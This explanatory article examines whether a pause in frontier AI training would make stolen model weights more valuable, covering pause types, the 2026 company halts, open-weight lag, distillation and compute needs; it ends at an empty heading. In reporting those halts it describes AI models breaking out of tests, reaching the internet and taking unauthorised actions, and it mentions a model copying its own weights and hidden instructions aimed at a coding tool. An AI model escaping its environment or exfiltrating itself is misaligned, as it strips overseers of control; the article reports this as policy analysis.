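# Theft of frontier AI model weights during a development pause

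## Model weights, pauses and the possible thieves

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. AI companies guard the weights of their frontier models (those at least as capable as any other model at the time), and some states and criminals have reasons to want them. In 2026, two leading companies halted part of their training over safety and security concerns, and some politicians and researchers want a far longer and wider pause. If training stopped everywhere, existing frontier models would stay at the frontier until it resumed, which might make them more tempting to steal.

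### What the file contains

To run a language model, software turns text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise. In pretraining, the first big stage, the computer repeatedly predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, measures how wrong each prediction was, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and the computer adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Running a model to get answers is called inference.

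Training accounts for nearly all the expense of producing a model's weights. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, told investors in its prospectus that training a frontier model can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). A thief who copies the weights avoids that time and expense. For example, a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, and an ordinary consumer hard drive can hold several times that. With suitable software, the copy behaves the same as the original. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft.

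Ordinary customers never receive the model's weights. They send text to the company's servers, and the company can refuse a request, look for signs of abuse or close the account. It can do none of this to someone who runs a stolen copy on their own machines. In *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal for how developers should react to a dangerous model, Alaga and Schuett want companies to restrict access to similar models they have already released. They add that nobody can do this once a developer has published the weights. The same is true of a stolen model. Police might seize one copy, but they could not show that it was the only one.

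### Four kinds of pause

A pause is a halt or tight limit on training more capable models. Proposals differ on who must pause and whether anything besides training must stop.

The loosest kind of pause is a voluntary halt by one company. The company chooses the trigger, decides which work to stop and starts again when it is satisfied, while its competitors carry on. Every halt in 2026 was of this kind.

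A national moratorium would legally bind all developers in one country. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called for something similar in November 2026, when she urged Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation that slows frontier development without stopping it (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Its main provisions would let regulators stop the training of a model that fails safety requirements and would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones (Business Today, *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*).

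Under an agreement between major powers, in practice at least the United States and China, the states would stop or slow training together and would need some way to check on each other. Much of the disagreement over pausing is about whether people mean this or a one-sided halt. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also points to the benefits of AI and believes that companies can build it safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the first reason seems to concern a pause by American companies alone, and would like Amodei to say whether he would favour one that included all relevant parties. The distinction also matters for theft, because a one-sided halt leaves somebody free to build a better model than the one worth stealing today.

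The most far-reaching kind of pause is a shutdown that restricts chips as well as training, for instance by capping or monitoring data centres that hold large numbers of chips. Because weights can't be used without chips, a shutdown could limit what a thief does with a stolen file, at least where the restriction holds. A ban on training alone would not restrict the thief's computers.

Most proposals of all four kinds leave existing models intact. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops training it, withholds it from customers and notifies other developers, who stop work on similar models. The developer keeps the failed model for an unknown length of time to study it, make it safer and eventually resume work on it. Alaga and Schuett want the developer to isolate the model and do more to prevent leaks and theft, which they expect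 may one day require "military-grade information security".

### What companies paused in 2026

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused first. In July 2026, its models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, the company announced that it had stopped deployment-focused RL, which prepares models for release, for two weeks, and that its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in its own post that immediately after the breach it had also paused inference with frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued.

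The second halt, in September, was wider and shorter. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an internal research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. RL training and internal inference restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the stop, so the halt began on about 20 September. During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents probe its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI gave this account of the restart on 23 October.

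Anthropic stopped work at least once for a similar reason. Around the start of September, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents including unauthorised actions by its model Claude Mythos 5 during a British government security test. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) called the pause temporary but gave no restart date. She also quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the slowdowns as a first step and asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

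Anthropic disclosed its next delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. It had put off pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against the theft of weights, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). On 30 November Amodei wrote of a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security around the new model's weights and the quality of its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). In the same passage, reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he added that no incident had prompted the decision. The two disclosures very probably describe the same delay, though Anthropic has not clearly linked them. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*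 (2026) reports that the run would start in January at the earliest, so this halt was still in force at the beginning of December.

Anthropic, a leading laboratory, judged its defences too weak for its next model, which it had not yet trained. It kept its existing models in service and continued smaller research projects. Business Today reported that the company might extend the delay if the work was unfinished in January.

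It is unclear how much really stopped. The sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* (techtrenches.dev) argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and points out that the company released two new models on 9 November, in the middle of all this. The blogger still accepts that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and that seems about right. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages, as it would have done anyway. The uncertainty also matters for theft, because a foreign intelligence service estimating how long today's best model will stay the best has to rely on much the same announcements.

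The blog post also mentions a delayed release, which is easy to confuse with a pause in training. According to Amodei, Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June. The weights still exist during such a delay, and the company may have a model stronger than any the public can buy.

States did not agree to a pause that autumn. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries had agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that under the dialogue the two sides would exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*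 (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in China later that month, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though VOA noted that no written statement included this. None of these measures limits training, and Trump has said he opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

The halts of 2026 provide little evidence about how thieves behave during a pause, because they lasted only days or weeks, each covered parts of one company's work, and other developers were free to move ahead.

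### Who might steal weights

Anthropic's prospectus warns of intrusion by states and state-sponsored hackers, insiders with access to its systems, applicants who might take a job under a false identity, and outsiders who put pressure on staff, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies write such passages partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the list is poor evidence of how likely these threats are, but it does show which ones the company thinks it has to plan for. The possible thieves differ in their aims and capabilities.

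Rival states with a frontier programme of their own want to catch up, or to avoid falling behind. They have intelligence services that can work on one target for years, and the chips and engineers to use a stolen model. American writers have China in mind. Amodei estimates that the best US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so under continued development a stolen model might save a Chinese laboratory about that much time. RogerDearnaley, a commenter under StanislavKrym's post, suspects that the gap has begun to widen because OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, which copies part of the other model's ability without needing its weights. If he is right, theft becomes more attractive as distillation, the cheaper method, gets harder.

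A state without a frontier programme could not build a frontier model in any useful time, with or without a pause. It can usually buy access to one, or download a weaker model whose weights are public, but theft would give it a strong model that no foreign company can monitor or switch off. It could use that model for espionage or weapons research, for example. Such a state may have capable spies, or the money to hire hackers, but lack the chips to run a large model for many users.

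Criminal groups mostly want money. They could demand a ransom for not publishing the weights, sell them, or run the model without its safeguards for fraud and hacking. They would have to rent or hijack computing power, and few could fund years of preparation as a state can. Terrorist groups have similarly limited means, but a ransom or a sale would not satisfy them.

Unlike the other groups, insiders already have legitimate access. Some might act for money, and others for a state that recruited them, threatened their relatives or placed them in the company. A few might act from conviction, for example because they believe that such models should belong to everybody or that their employer is wrong to hold one back. These insiders might publish the weights, which would give every other group free access to them.

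The groups that might steal model weights overlap and trade with one another. A state may work through an insider, and a criminal may steal for a buyer, so the person who takes the file may not be the one who gains most from it. A model that copied its own weights to outside computers would be a different danger, because there would be no human thief whose decision a pause could affect.

A thief's expected gain from an attempt is roughly the chance of success multiplied by the value of the copy, minus the losses from trying, which include punishment and retaliation as well as money. The value of the copy depends on how much better it is than anything else the thief could get, and on how long it stays better. A pause could change any of these terms, and could push the expected gain in opposite directions, since the model might stay ahead for longer while the laboratory gains time to secure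 it. Weights are already worth stealing, so the question is whether a pause would raise the expected gain from stealing them compared with continued development, and for which thieves.

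## How a pause changes the value of existing weights

If an almost equally good model is free to download, a thief gains very little by stealing weights. If the free models are much worse but will catch up within months, the gain is large but brief. A pause can make that gain last for years or leave it unchanged, depending on how quickly the thief's alternatives improve during the pause.

### A simple model of the value

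One way to write the value of a theft is

V = ∫₀ᵀ [A − B(t)] dt

where A is the ability of the stolen model and B(t) is the ability, t months after the theft, of the thief's best substitute, meaning the best model the thief can get without stealing weights. T is the useful life of the stolen copy, the time until a substitute catches up with it. In words, take the stolen model's lead in each month and add up the months. The formula is the author's own illustration. Nobody has fitted it to data, and it leaves out the chance of success and the cost of trying.

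A gap-month is the stolen model's lead over its substitutes on the day of the theft, held for one month. If development continues and the substitutes close the gap evenly over four months, the lead averages half its initial size, so the thief gains 2 gap-months. The owner will probably have trained a better model by then, but the thief's copy will not have improved.

Now suppose that a 36-month pause begins on the day of the theft and freezes the substitutes too. The lead stays at 1, so the thief gains 36 gap-months, 18 times the 2 gained without a pause. (The substitutes would still need four months to catch up afterwards, which would add another 2.) A pause of the same length might instead forbid only models stronger than today's best. The leading laboratory would still have to stop, but the others could train up to that level and close the gap in four months as before, so the value would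 fall back to 2.

The rise therefore comes from freezing the substitutes. Real pauses would probably slow them without stopping them, for example because some developers cheat or because the limits don't cover every kind of training:

| Speed of the substitutes during a 36-month pause | Time to close the gap | Value of a theft on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 months | 2 gap-months |
| A quarter of normal | 16 months | 8 gap-months |
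| A tenth of normal | 40 months | about 20 gap-months |
| Zero | Never during the pause | 36 gap-months |

Even an imperfect freeze greatly raises the value of existing weights. By this reasoning, though, the halts of 2026 barely changed the value of a theft, because they let the developers of most substitute models continue.

The model makes two assumptions that could mislead. First, it counts a month three years from now as much as a month today. A criminal who expects to be in prison or out of money within a year would count only the first 12 gap-months, which would make the weights worth six times their normal value instead of 18 times. Second, it assumes that half the lead is half as useful. For some purposes, however, the thief needs an AI model that can do a particular job, and a substitute that can almost do it is worthless.

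*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) contains the closest published calculation to this model. It concerns a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Each outside group finds an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ. A group's λ is the sum of its rates for the separate routes: developing a model independently, stealing one, distilling one, buying access through a middleman, or using a competitor's release. Keeping a model private therefore delays only the groups that have no other quick route. The baseline assumes that capable adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders 1.43 years.

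At the adversaries' rate of 0.95 a year, the chance that they still have no substitute is e^(−0.95t), or 39% after one year and 6% after three. Over a three-year pause that left every route open, a stolen copy would give them an expected one year of advantage. If the pause closed all the other routes, the copy would give them the full three years. The increase is threefold instead of eighteenfold because the assumed wait for a substitute is about a year instead of four months, and because a substitute in this model arrives all at once. The rate also includes theft, so it somewhat overstates how fast the other routes work. The multiplier of 18 is sensitive to how quickly substitutes would have arrived without a pause.

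Commey also lets each group decide how much effort, e, to put into the search. The best choice satisfies

c·e = v·k / (λ₀ + k·e + ρ)²

where v is the value of access, k is how much effort speeds up the search, c sets the cost of effort, ρ is the rate at which the group discounts the future, and λ₀ is the rate at which substitutes turn up without any effort. If λ₀ falls, the right-hand side grows, and the group tries harder. A pause that dries up free substitutes would have that effect, although Commey does not apply the formula to pauses. The effort could go into distillation or smuggled access as well as theft. The calculation also assumes that the rates stay constant and that no shock hits every group at once, and an international pause would be exactly such a shock.

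### Open-weight models

An open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, is the substitute most like a stolen model. Users can run it in private and change it as they please, including by removing its safeguards. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", meaning that somebody has edited out their refusals, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Since a thief could download an open-weight model instead, stealing a model gains them only its extra capability.

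Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that extra capability in May 2026. Since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on an index that combines many tests into one score. For instance, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4. Such scores are quite uncertain, and the ranges for these two models overlap (148 to 159 and 156 to 167). The gap had widened slightly since the previous October, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

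Open-weight models seem to lag somewhat further at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page placed the newer GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch's own cyber index. Both organizations' estimates cover only cyber tasks, so neither should be used as an estimate of the general lag.

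Other measurements give longer lags. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier across five domains. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, attributes much of the difference to the choice of tests. CAISI uses one private benchmark and its own scoring method for another benchmark, and such choices greatly affect the total. The newsletter adds that both CAISI and Epoch run coding tests in a simple standard set-up, without the software that developers train their models to use, so either lag may differ from what users see in practice.

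Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't have seen, and concludes that public benchmarks understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. The analysis acknowledges that its data are rough. Private tests could also make open models look worse than they are, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host the models, and poor hosting could lower the scores.

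If the true lag is 8 months, a theft without a pause yields 4 gap-months, and a 36-month freeze multiplies the value by 9 instead of 18. But the lead would also be larger, so each gap-month would be worth more. A wider gap makes weights more attractive with or without a pause, and the pause accounts for a smaller share of the attraction.

Whether a pause would freeze open-weight models depends mainly on Chinese companies, which make most of the leading ones. The gap between open-weight models and the frontier would last if these companies stopped at their present level, but close if they were allowed to train up to the frontier and publish the weights. They could also stop publishing voluntarily. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, reports that Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models private. That trend is doubtful, because Anthropic competes with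 these companies and campaigns for tighter controls on selling them chips, and because Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model two months after the essay. If the trend is real, it matters because a would-be thief outside China couldn't download a private Chinese model instead of stealing weights.

The gap could also narrow suddenly during a complete freeze, because a company that already has a strong closed model could publish its weights without training anything new. That would immediately improve the best substitute available to everyone.

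### Paid access

People who want a frontier model for ordinary work can rent one. In July, Anthropic's Fable cost $50 per million output tokens (short pieces of text, often part of a word), according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Kimi K3 cost $15, GLM-5.2 $4.40 and DeepSeek V4 $0.87. At Fable's price, a million dollars buys 20 billion output tokens, more than most organisations could use for a project. For a customer with permitted uses, a stolen frontier model is roughly as useful as a rented one. This stays true during a pause, because the company keeps selling the best model in existence.

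Paid access is no substitute for stolen weights when the customer needs secrecy or wants help that the company refuses. According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. An intelligence service may not want to reveal its targets to a foreign company by asking about them. For these users, the alternative to a stolen model is an open-weight one, so how far open-weight models lag behind determines the stolen model's value.

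Some models are not available to the public. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April to selected partners only. Outsiders cannot rent access to such a model, so even a thief with harmless plans would gain capability by stealing it. A pause could make more models unavailable if companies withdraw their strongest products while they study the dangers. Withdrawal may still be the right decision, but it gives some previously satisfied customers a reason to want a copy.

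### Distillation

A developer with enough chips and a reasonable model to start from can train that model on a frontier model's answers instead of stealing its weights.

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on what its title calls "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies" (NSA, *News & Highlights*). The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). They also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

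The allegations against each company are fairly specific, as summarised by Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*:

| Company | What the US agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT, from mid-2025, to build its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
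| MiniMax | Extraction of reasoning steps and reinforcement learning data, and attempts to manipulate Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, with hidden instructions |
| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding ability in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026 |

The agencies describe fraudulent accounts and requests sent through several channels to get around the American companies' terms of use. According to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), they also allege that the Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers to save money. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's well-known training cost figure of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

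DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to AP's request for comment, but China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless. It described distillation as common practice in both countries and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry had taken the same position in July, when American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the ministry rejected that accusation outright while arguing that everybody distils. Both claims could be true, but if Moonshot did not distil Fable, it does not need the defence that everybody distils.

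Other evidence supports the basic accusation. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar complaints earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Helen Toner, a researcher on US-China competition and former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee in April that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, though she limited that judgement to the practice itself (Toner, 2026). The two American companies compete with the accused, and the agencies serve a government in a trade dispute, so they all have an interest in the accusation. Large-scale distillation seems very likely to have happened, but it is much less certain how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from it, and "the core" may well be an exaggeration.

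Stolen weights are worth less to a laboratory that can use distillation, because distillation helps its own models catch up. Distillation has not closed the gap, at least on the open-weight figures, which already include any gains Chinese companies made from it. AP reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent argued China can "never get ahead" because it distils American models. That would follow only if Chinese companies had no other way to make progress.

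A pause would affect distillation in two opposite ways. Under continued development, the copied model soon becomes outdated, and the copier has to start again with its successor. A pause would give the copier more time to collect the original's answers and correct mistakes. But distillation involves training, so a pause that forbids laggards to train better models also forbids this route to the frontier, at least on paper. Enforcement might be difficult, because distillation can be far cheaper than developing a similar model from scratch, and a smaller training run is presumably easier to hide. Distillation would therefore probably account for some of the progress laggards make despite a pause.

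Measures against distillation, such as hiding a model's reasoning steps or closing suspicious accounts, also make theft more attractive because they slow the substitutes for theft. In the illustration, slowing these substitutes to a quarter of normal speed raises the value of a theft from 2 gap-months to 8.

### What lowers the value

A state whose laboratories already have an equally good model gains hardly any capability by stealing another, though it might want a copy to look for weaknesses in a system that its rival's army uses. A pause could put more states in this position. If an agreement let Chinese laboratories catch up before the limits took hold, China, the most capable potential thief, would lose most of its reason to steal, and stolen weights would remain of little value to it for as long as the pause lasted.

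A pause also removes one of the fears that drive states to steal. In a race, the trailing state worries less about its rival's current model than about the next one, and about the successor that model will help build. Anthropic wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China and expects AI systems to speed up the development of their successors. A Chinese official who takes that seriously has a strong reason to steal American weights now, to avoid falling too far behind. During a pause that both sides observe, the leader will not build a better model that it could use to pull ahead.

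This reassurance works only if the trailing state believes its rival has stopped. If it suspected a covert project, meaning a secret AI programme in breach of the pause, its fear would return and might even grow, because nobody outside the project could see how far ahead the secret model was.

The formula for V does not capture this motive, since it compares the stolen model with the thief's own alternatives, not with the rival's plans. For a state that is behind, a freezing pause strengthens one reason to steal, because the copy stays useful for longer, and weakens another, because there is less danger of being left behind. Nobody has measured either effect. The second might well be larger in a trusted pause between states whose models are a few months apart. Only the first applies to criminals, since they do not fear being left behind.

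### One theft instead of many

In a race, a stolen model loses its lead as substitutes catch up. If substitutes are four months behind, a thief who always wants a better model than those must steal nine times in 36 months. Let one gap-month be a month spent with the full four-month lead. Each theft then yields 2 gap-months, because the lead shrinks steadily to zero over four months, and the nine thefts yield 18. If a 36-month pause stops the substitutes from improving, one theft on the first day yields 36.

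A pause changes which methods of theft make sense. Repeated theft requires lasting access, so the thief has to stay hidden after each copy and avoid any method that works only once. A thief who needs a single copy can use up a valuable method, such as an unknown software flaw or a recruited employee who will flee abroad the same night. If the laboratory discovers the theft a week later and fixes every weakness, it protects its later models, but during a pause there may be none for years.

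A pause also gives the thief more time. In a race, a theft that takes a year to prepare is risky because the weights may be outdated by then. During a pause they stay valuable, so a spy who joins a company in the first year can still steal them in the second. An earlier theft is worth more, however. One halfway through the 36 months yields 18 gap-months, and one with six months left yields 6. The most valuable time to steal is therefore the start of the pause, or just before it if the thief sees it coming. Laboratories that plan to use the pause to improve their security would be least secure at that point.

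A thief would not know in advance how long the pause will last. If a government expects the agreement to collapse after six months, it would value stolen weights at about 6 gap-months plus the 2 for catching up afterwards, which is four times the normal value. Thieves have the strongest incentive to act when everyone expects the pause to last, even though the same expectation makes states less afraid of a race.

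### Who loses the option to build

Very few actors could build a frontier model before a pause, so the concern that people will steal what they can no longer build applies only to those few. Anthropic describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories pursuing the frontier. The company has an interest in presenting the contest this way, but the leading models in Epoch AI's table do come from those two countries.

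An agreement that bound both countries would stop China from catching up by openly training its own models. China would then have to accept its position, distil American models, train covertly or steal weights. Accepting its position would be hardest if the agreement froze its laboratories several months behind. If only American companies halted, Chinese laboratories would go on training and, at their present pace, would overtake the halted models after about the length of their current lag. Until then, stolen American weights would be worth about as much to China as they are without a halt, since its substitutes for them would improve just as fast. Once Chinese models were ahead, the United States would have more reason to steal than China would.

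For a state without a frontier programme, the pause changes only the useful life of a stolen copy. The state's best private substitute for stolen weights is an open-weight model. If a pause freezes open-weight models four months behind the frontier, the value of a theft rises by a factor of 18, the same as for a state that had lost the ability to train. A state without a frontier programme would still need chips to run the stolen model.

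Criminals may find that open-weight models are already good enough. In a study from October, listed on Epoch AI's page, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. A gang that wants such attacks can download the model and does not need stolen weights, with or without a pause. Commey writes that a model may be an adequate substitute for finding software flaws but a poor one for carrying out a whole intrusion without human help. The value of a theft to a criminal therefore depends on whether the planned crime requires capabilities that frontier models have and the best open-weight model lacks.

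For a criminal who means to sell the weights or demand a ransom, the price depends on what alternatives the buyer or owner has. A buyer will pay more for a copy that stays useful for three years. The owner will also pay more to keep the weights secret, because it can't replace the exposed model with a better one during a pause and may have to rely on income from that model until training resumes.

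The same reasoning applies to an employee who steals for a state, since the state decides what to offer. But an employee who wants to publish the weights out of conviction may not care how long the model stays ahead of its substitutes, so gap-months can't be used to estimate what they would risk.

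## What stolen weights allow a thief to do, and how many chips that takes

A thief needs chips to run a stolen model, and the number of chips limits what the thief can do. One server may be enough to get answers from the model. Serving millions of customers takes thousands of servers, and building a better model can take hundreds of thousands of chips.

### Running one copy

To answer quickly, a model needs its weights in the chips' own memory, because the software reads them again for every new piece of text. The space they need is the number of weights (also called parameters) multiplied by the size of each. A model with a trillion 8-bit (one-byte) weights therefore needs about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a standard server holds eight of these chips, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes. That leaves about 128 gigabytes for the intermediate results that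 the software keeps for each conversation, which is plenty for a few users but not for hundreds who all submit long documents.

| Model | Memory for the weights | Fewest H200 chips that can hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters at 4 bits | 500 gigabytes | 4 |
| 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits | 1,000 gigabytes | 8 |
| 1 trillion parameters at 16 bits | 2,000 gigabytes | 15 |
| 5 trillion parameters at 8 bits | 5,000 gigabytes | 36 |

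Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so a trillion parameters is only an example. Using fewer bits per weight saves memory but can make the answers worse.

A server of this kind costs a few hundred thousand dollars, and cloud companies rent them by the hour. If one produced 1,000 tokens a second across all conversations, an illustrative round number, it would produce about 32 billion tokens a year. At the $50 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Fable in July, a customer would pay nearly $1.6 million for that output.

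A thief can run a frontier model on a tiny fraction of the hardware that its owner needs to train the next one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the hardware of xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, cost $7 billion. It needed about 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households. If past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 will contain 2 million chips and cost $200 billion.

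### Removing the safeguards

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A thief can remove these refusals, as users of open-weight models already do, with far less computing power than the original training took. The thief could then use the model for surveillance, fraud, hacking or weapons research. Intelligence services, criminals and terrorists might want this, and it is probably the main reason groups with few chips would want a copy.

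A pause that stops alternative models from improving lengthens a stolen model's useful life, which makes it more valuable for work that goes on for years, such as surveillance. The effect on hacking is less clear. While development continues, software companies soon get a better model than the thief has and can use it to find flaws first. During a pause, their best model is no better than the stolen one, but they have years to search their existing software with it, and the thief can't use the flaws they repair. A stolen model might therefore become less useful for hacking during a long pause, even though nobody has built a better one.

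Some thieves need the model only briefly, to answer a few questions, so they gain nothing if the stolen weights stay useful for a long time. Without a pause, they could wait some months and download an equally good open-weight model. If the pause also freezes open-weight models, the wait may last for years, which gives an impatient group more reason to steal. But the freeze also keeps the capability from every group that can't steal it, and this may well matter more, since few groups could steal from a frontier laboratory.

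### Whether a small thief is dangerous

People who worry about AI disagree on how much harm a small group could do with stolen weights. One view is that it could not do much, because a dangerous project would need chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and buying and running that many in secret is difficult. At $300,000 a server, $300 million buys 1,000 servers. Proponents of this view admit they are unsure how much computing power the dangerous uses would take.

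Some kinds of misuse need only a few answers from the model. A group that wanted help with a weapon capable of mass harm could get it from a small amount of inference and would not need the model afterwards. Even brief access to one server might be enough.

The two sides are partly worried about different dangers. The first side worries mainly about AI systems that could take control from humanity, and considers misuse by people a much smaller risk. It also doubts that many people would carry out a plan likely to kill them along with everyone else. Someone who accepts all of this can still want to keep the weights away from a group whose aim is to kill thousands of people rather than everyone.

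The available evidence on hacking favours the reply. The Firefox attacks that GLM-5.3 produced in the October study cost roughly $1,000 each, so a criminal group would not need a supercomputer to do serious damage. For weapons, the cost of getting answers from the model is a poor guide to the danger, because the group would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. The claim about hundreds of millions of dollars is most convincing for large-scale work, such as monitoring a whole population or doing frontier AI research.

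### Selling, renting out or publishing the model

A thief who can't make good use of the weights could sell them to somebody who can. The most likely buyers are states, especially those that have chips and fear falling behind. If a state paid $100 million, that would be a fortune for a criminal group but less than 2% of the cost of Colossus's hardware.

The buyer's alternatives limit the price of stolen weights. China's military, for instance, can already buy good models at home. ETO, a technology data project at Georgetown University, analysed thousands of the military's AI procurement documents from the past three years. According to ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, the military is buying models that developers trained on American computing power or distilled from American models. ETO presents this as a reason to restrict chip sales.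 A buyer with such models would probably pay a high price for stolen weights only if the stolen model were clearly better.

A pause that freezes those alternatives raises the price, so this use becomes more attractive to criminals and to insiders who want money. But as with any file, the seller can keep a copy and sell it again, and the buyer cannot rule this out. A state that wants an advantage over its rivals would therefore pay less for a model that they might soon buy too, though resale would matter less to a state that only wants a private model for its own use.

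Renting the model out to the public is a worse business. If the server in the example were busy every second, it would earn about $4,300 a day at Fable's price, or about $1,300 at Kimi K3's price of $15 per million tokens. The owner has many more chips and can produce each answer more cheaply, so it could undercut the thief. Even if the thief had taken an unreleased model, the owner could respond by releasing it. The owner could also prove where the model came from, for example by training it in advance to give a particular answer to a secret phrase and later trying that phrase on the suspected service.

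This changes if the owner is not allowed to release the model, or has withdrawn it because of its dangers. The thief is then the only supplier, including for customers who relied on the model. A pause that takes strong models off the market would create that opportunity, mostly for criminals, who could also serve customers banned by the AI companies. A state with plenty of chips might instead supply the model to its own ministries and companies. Selling access abroad would risk exposing the theft.

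Publishing the weights takes hardly any chips and earns nothing. A state that published stolen weights would lose its advantage, and the laboratory would learn of the theft and tighten its security. The state would lose even more during a pause, because its advantage would otherwise have lasted longer. It might still publish if it had few chips and mainly wanted to end a rival's lead, provided it could hide its part in the theft. A pause could strengthen the motive of an insider who thinks everyone should have the model, since the company may keep a finished model unreleased for years.

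### Using the model for AI research

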